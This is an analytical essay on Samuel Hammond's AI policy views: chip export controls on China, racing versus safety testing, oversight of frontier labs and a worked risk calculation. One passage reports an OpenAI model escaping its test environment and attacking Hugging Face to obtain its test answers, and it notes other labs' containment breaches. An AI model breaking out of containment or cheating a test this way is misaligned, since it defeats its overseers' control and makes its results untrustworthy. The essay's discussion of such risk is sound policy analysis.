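Opponents of the controls often say, with some justification, that the controls push China to make its own chips. The food delivery company Meituan says it trained its 1.6-trillion-parameter model, LongCat 2.0, entirely on Chinese chips. The analyst Paul Triolo told Fortune (2026) that this "would have been inconceivable in October 2022", when the controls began. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) uses DeepSeek to make a similar argument, saying the company got its results from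 better memory management and synthetic data rather than the most advanced chips.

Still, China was spending heavily on chipmaking long before 2022, so the controls can't have caused all of its progress. A model's size is also not a measure of its training time, cost or quality. Feith says China's best AI chips are falling further behind America's, and in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* the former official Chris McGuire rejects Huang's remark that China is "nanoseconds behind". Even Chatham House accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' compute. DeepSeek's chief executive has called hardware his biggest bottleneck, a remark Hammond cited on TBPN.

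Huang argues that America is best off when the world builds its AI on American technology. On this view, selling chips to China keeps Chinese programmers using Nvidia's software and takes customers away from Huawei. He also told the Senate that America should get the best chips first and have more of them than anyone else, which is compatible with selling China older ones.

Such dependence is useful mainly because America can threaten to cut off the supply. If America never intends to do so, it gets some revenue and a larger market for its software, but little hold over China. If it does intend to, it already accepts export controls and is only delaying them until China has more chips. Beijing doesn't seem eager to be dependent anyway, given its own import rules. Supplying China also takes resources away from other buyers. Each H20 used scarce resources that could have gone into chips for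 American developers, according to the July 2025 letter described in Export Compliance Daily's *Lawmakers Former Officials Call on Trump to Reverse Decision to Allow H20* (2025). Huang has the weaker case here, at least while American companies want more chips than they can get.

Timing is a harder problem for Hammond. The controls might slow China now but leave it with a stronger chip industry later. That trade-off is good if AGI arrives in 2028 but might be bad if it arrives in 2045. Hammond expects it soon. The August letter also gives reasons for controls that don't depend on AGI, including cyber-warfare and weapons, but these justify a narrower policy than trying to hold back China's whole AI industry.

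The bills Hammond supports would also take effect at very different speeds. Chinese laboratories need new chips for each generation of models, so a ban on chips or remote access can slow them within a year or two. A ban on equipment, such as the MATCH Act, might take five years to have much effect, because Chinese factories can keep using the machines they have. The MATCH Act will therefore hardly affect who reaches AGI first if Hammond is right that it is close, though it may be the most important of the three bills if AGI is further off.

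## How he weighs the race against safety

Hammond has warned about AGI for as long as he has urged the United States to build it first. In May 2023, he called in Politico for a "Manhattan Project for AI safety", and two months later he told the White House that reaching AGI first should be the main goal of American strategy. The two aims can conflict, since one way to finish sooner is to spend less time checking that the system is safe.

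### What he wants the government to do at home

Hammond begins his ninety-five theses of 2024 by arguing that the government should closely monitor the frontier laboratories, the few companies that build the most capable models. He would require any company that uses more than a set amount of compute to train a model to test it for dangerous abilities and disclose the results. He wrote that, as a temporary measure, this is "as light-touch and well-targeted as it gets". President Biden's 2023 executive order set the threshold at 10^26 operations, several times what GPT-4 took to train, so it affected hardly anyone at the time.

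Some people in the technology industry would rather regulate risky uses of AI than the technology itself. Hammond thinks this sounds friendlier to business but covers far more of it, and Zvi Mowshowitz agrees in his point-by-point response. Officials policing uses have to watch everyone who uses AI, rather than the handful of companies doing training runs. Hammond also denies that testing would shut out small competitors, because a company that can spend $100 million on a training run can afford a safety test. Mowshowitz adds that the concern should be failing the test rather than its cost.

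Compute is a rough measure of a model's danger, and it becomes less accurate over time. As budgets grow, ordinary models cross a fixed compute threshold, while better training methods let dangerous ones stay under it. Distillation, which the White House accuses Moonshot of, also lets dangerous models stay under the threshold. Hammond was right to call the threshold temporary, and by late 2026 it is a much weaker test than it was in 2024.

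The legal basis was weaker still. Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives the president powers over industry, to make the laboratories report. Hammond defended this, and Mowshowitz accepted it mainly because Congress seemed unable to pass anything. But a president can repeal another president's order. Trump had promised to repeal this one, which Mowshowitz gave as a reason to think Biden would be better for AI safety. A few months later Hammond recommended Trump, who repealed the order on his first day in office. The voluntary scheme of June 2026 is a poor replacement.

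Outside the frontier laboratories, Hammond mostly wants less regulation. He thinks it unwise to write a comprehensive AI law while nobody knows exactly what it will be regulating, and he expects old rules to hold back the use of AI more than new ones will. He also argues that legislators write laws assuming the police will miss most violations, so if AI makes it easy to catch every one, the same laws will become far harsher without anyone voting for the change. Mowshowitz thought this point was important and neglected. He was less sure than Hammond that states should keep out of AI regulation, and saw a case for California's safety bill, SB 1047, as a second-best option while Congress was doing nothing.

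Mowshowitz agreed with 71 of the theses, disagreed with 23 and could not decide about one. He put his agreement at about 60% after leaving out plain facts and statements hedged with "may". Many of his disagreements had little to do with oversight. For instance, he thought Hammond misread the motives of people who favour open-source AI and was too hopeful that human workers would stay in demand.

### Is superintelligence optional?

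Hammond headed one group of theses "The AI wave is inevitable, superintelligence isn't". He argued that a few American companies were choosing to pursue superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and that people could use advanced AI to cure diseases and speed up science without building it. He called creating superintelligence "inherently dangerous and destabilizing", even if alignment (getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend) turned out to be easy.

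Mowshowitz agreed about the danger but thought superintelligence would be extremely hard to avoid altogether. He also wondered how long the companies would stay free to choose as pressure on them grew.

If Hammond is right that a few American companies are driving the push for superintelligence, then China isn't forcing America to build it. His position is consistent if the United States can reach AGI first, benefit from the productivity boom and stop there. But AGI could also do AI research, so stopping would mean not using the most useful researchers available while a rival catches up. A country that won the race because it feared coming second seems unlikely to do that.

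Hammond also called the choice between accelerating and decelerating a false one, because the path a technology takes matters more than its speed. Mowshowitz agreed that the path matters more, but pointed out that speed determines how much time people have to find a better path and move onto it. This is a good reply to anyone who wants to develop a technology quickly while guiding it carefully.

### The Manhattan Project for safety

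Hammond's Manhattan Project was meant to make AI safer, unlike the military "Manhattan Projects" in the draft order he later cited in favour of Trump. In the Politico essay he proposed that the government bring together the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to share their plans in confidence and agree on safety procedures. The government would also build highly secure data centres isolated from outside networks. Companies would have to train and test risky models there, so that a misbehaving model could not get onto the internet. They would also have to work together on alignment, and outside scientists would get access to large models to study how they work.

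The plan deals with the race inside America, which people usually ignore when they talk about China. OpenAI has more reason to fear Anthropic's next model than DeepSeek's. If the three companies could see one another's plans, each could spend longer on testing without worrying that the others were using the time to get ahead.

Having America's best AI researchers train its most powerful models at a secure government site might make the race with China worse. To Beijing, the site would look a lot like a weapons programme, whatever Washington called it. Hammond could reply that a visible safety programme is less frightening than a secret military one, but he would need some way to let China verify the difference.

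### An overbearing state or a collapsing one

Hammond's essay *AI and Leviathan* is about what happens to governments when powerful AI spreads. He has illustrated the problem with glasses that let people see through walls and clothes. If everyone had them, people might get used to the loss of privacy, line their houses with lead, or demand that the state confiscate the glasses, which would take very intrusive policing.

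AI could push a country towards mass surveillance, or towards a state that can no longer do its job. If anyone can have an AI file a competent lawsuit for a few dollars, the courts will get more cases than judges can hear. Citizens may then turn to private companies for protection and justice, or accept a much more powerful government. Mowshowitz agreed that giving everyone equally powerful AI would probably lead to more surveillance.

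In *Ninety-five theses on AI*, Hammond went further, writing that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, would probably bring state collapse or regime change "even under best case scenarios". He wanted deep reforms of the civil service and procurement, and the most productive Congress since Franklin Roosevelt's time. Mowshowitz doubted that Congress could keep up, and he thought it should get a few big things right and let the rest of the government react.

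Hammond expects institutions to have little time to adapt. In the Center for Humane Technology interview, he said that AGI was "quite near" and that the transition would probably be much more compressed than earlier ones. So speed can do harm even if America wins and nothing goes wrong with the AI itself. If reforming the courts and the civil service takes ten years, getting AGI two years sooner leaves two fewer years to do it. In the essay on Trump, Hammond counts the benefit of American institutions holding the advantage, but not the damage that arriving early might do to them.

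### His writing in 2026

In August 2026, Hammond argued in "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" that the dangers of AI were no longer theoretical. The title comes from Goethe's poem about an apprentice who enchants a broom to fetch water, can't make it stop, and gets two brooms when he chops it in half. In the opening, reprinted by the Foundation for American Innovation, Hammond says the poem captures the current state of AI alignment. His main example is an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment in July and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find the answers to its test. According to Hammond, the agents were on the open internet for six days before anyone detected them.

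There were mitigating circumstances. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* explains that the test was about hacking and that OpenAI had switched off some of the model's usual guardrails. The same post reports that Hammond distinguishes an AI that merely misbehaves, as this one did, from a "rogue AI" that has escaped its servers and is working to evade human control. He was alarmed, but he wasn't claiming that people had permanently lost control.

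Hammond also noted that Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot had reported AIs breaking containment. Moonshot is Chinese and the other two are American, so the problem doesn't depend much on the developer's country, and an American victory would not solve it.

The following month a large group of researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, published GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* It describes how automated research could compress years of progress into months. Thousands of people now work on frontier AI, but a company could run enough copies of an AI researcher to do the work of millions more, and these copies would help build better successors. Anthropic reported that in August AI was doing 26% of its research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier.

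By November Hammond was using similar language. In *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team*, he renamed the Foundation's AI programme "Super Intelligence Policy" and wrote that today's leading models are already superintelligent "by any commonsense definition". He called the territory "exciting, dangerous, and truly uncharted" and said how to govern it is perhaps the most important policy question of our time.

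Two years earlier he had said people could choose not to build superintelligence. Part of the change is in the definition. The theses were about a single, unified superintelligence, while the announcement covers persistent agents that beat human experts "along multiple dimensions". Still, he now treats superintelligence as something to govern and prepare for rather than avoid.

His view of China has changed less. The November announcement doesn't mention the country, but in August, fifteen days after "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" came out, he signed the letter calling for tighter chip controls. He now puts more emphasis on danger but still supports the policies meant to preserve the US lead. His concern about safety isn't new either, since the Politico essay came first.

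### Does racing make a catastrophe likelier?

A company that spends three months testing a model for safety loses three months, and the delay matters more the closer its rivals are. If each company fears that another will finish first, all of them may test less than they would like to. Governments can behave similarly, treating any rule that slows their own companies as helping the enemy.

Talking about a race can also help create one. China isn't clearly rushing to build AGI, but it would have more reason to if American officials said the winner would dominate the world. GovAI warns that an intelligence explosion could turn a modest lead into a decisive one, and that even the prospect of this could provoke international conflict.

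The usual reply is that a secure lead gives a country time to be cautious. If it is six months ahead, it can spend five months on testing and still finish first. On this view a close race is the most dangerous kind, because neither country can stop to test without falling behind, and America should try to get far enough ahead to slow down.

That works only if somebody slows down. A lead of two or three months, which is Graylin's estimate for spring 2026, doesn't leave time for much testing, and a government that is frightened of losing may never feel secure enough to slow down. Hammond's proposed oversight of the laboratories could help by letting the government see when a model is dangerous, which would give it a reason to stop. But the government would also need the power to make the companies wait, which a voluntary scheme doesn't provide.

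### An illustrative calculation

A rough calculation shows how much extra danger a race could justify. The figures are invented for illustration, and none of them are Hammond's. Suppose that:

- racing raises the chance that America reaches AGI first by 10 percentage points;
- there is a 20% chance that being first gives a decisive advantage;
- a decisive Chinese win would be half as bad as a catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something close to it.

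The benefit of racing is then 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.01, or 1% of the badness of a catastrophe. Racing is therefore worth it only if it adds less than 1 percentage point to the risk of catastrophe, and that is before counting its financial cost. The limit moves a lot when the assumptions change:

| Assumption changed | Racing pays if it adds less than |
|---|---|
| None | 1 point |
| Decisive advantage is 50% likely | 2.5 points |
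| Racing raises America's chance by only 3 points | 0.3 points |
| A Chinese win is a tenth as bad as a catastrophe | 0.2 points |
| A Chinese win is as bad as a catastrophe | 2 points |

One percentage point is small compared with the risks that some experts expect. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI could kill everyone above 10%, according to Center for Data Innovation's *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Paul Christiano, who pioneered training AI from human feedback, warned of a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause. These are estimates of the total risk, not of the part that racing adds. But if the total is 10%, racing fails the test if it raises that risk by a tenth, to 11%, and skipping a few months of safety work could easily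 do that. Someone who thinks the total is 1% has much less reason to worry, because racing would have to double the risk to fail.

Hammond's side can fairly add that it also matters how careful the winner is. If a Chinese AGI were 5 percentage points more likely to end in catastrophe than an American one, raising America's odds of winning by 10 points would remove half a point of risk, raising the limit from 1 point to 1.5. The escapes at both American and Chinese laboratories give little reason to assume a difference that large.

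Automated research makes a decisive advantage more likely, which raises the limit, but it also leaves people less time to notice that something has gone wrong, so it doesn't settle the question for either side.

### Why chip controls are different

Slowing China down can produce the same lead as speeding America up, with less risk. Suppose an American company would finish AGI in 24 months, with the last six spent on safety work, and a Chinese company would finish in 27. The American company could extend its lead from three months to six by dropping three months of safety work. Chip controls that delay the Chinese company by three months would have the same effect on the lead, and the American company would still do all its safety work.

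In the calculation, chip controls and a reckless sprint at home bring the same benefit, but the controls don't directly add risk. If the American company uses some of the extra lead for testing, the risk falls. So Hammond can consistently support the controls while opposing the sprint. The controls are the part of his China policy that fits best with his fears about AI.

The distinction is less clear in practice. The July 2025 letter on the H20 argued that chips kept from China can go to American developers. That helps America win, but it also speeds up AI at home, which is a drawback for safety. American companies also compete with one another, so delaying China won't make any of them more patient unless the government limits the race at home too.

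China could respond in several ways, any of which could cancel the advantage of slowing it down. A Chinese lab short of chips might cut safety testing first, since testing uses compute that could go into a better model. It might also copy American models, or the Chinese government might try to steal them. If Beijing believed that America was about to gain permanent control, it might do something much worse.

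Controls might also make it harder for the two countries to agree to slow down together, which could reduce the risk more than either could alone. They haven't prevented talks so far. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Trump met Xi Jinping on 19 November, the day the rule on remote access to chips took effect, and said afterwards that they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails". According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), the Communist Party's theory journal had warned four days before Trump's announcement that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival, though it didn't call for slowing down.

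The guardrails are still too vague to plan around. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions, but jacquesthibs notes that China's own record of the meeting adds little detail. A strategy from the think tank RAND, described by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 473*, would have America seek an advantage while building the technology to verify possible agreements. Chip controls could fit this strategy, because access to chips is one of the few things America could offer China in return for restraint. But the AI OVERWATCH Act, which Hammond wants passed, would keep the president from offering Blackwell chips for at least 18 months. If AGI is as close as Hammond thinks, such a deal may matter most during those months.
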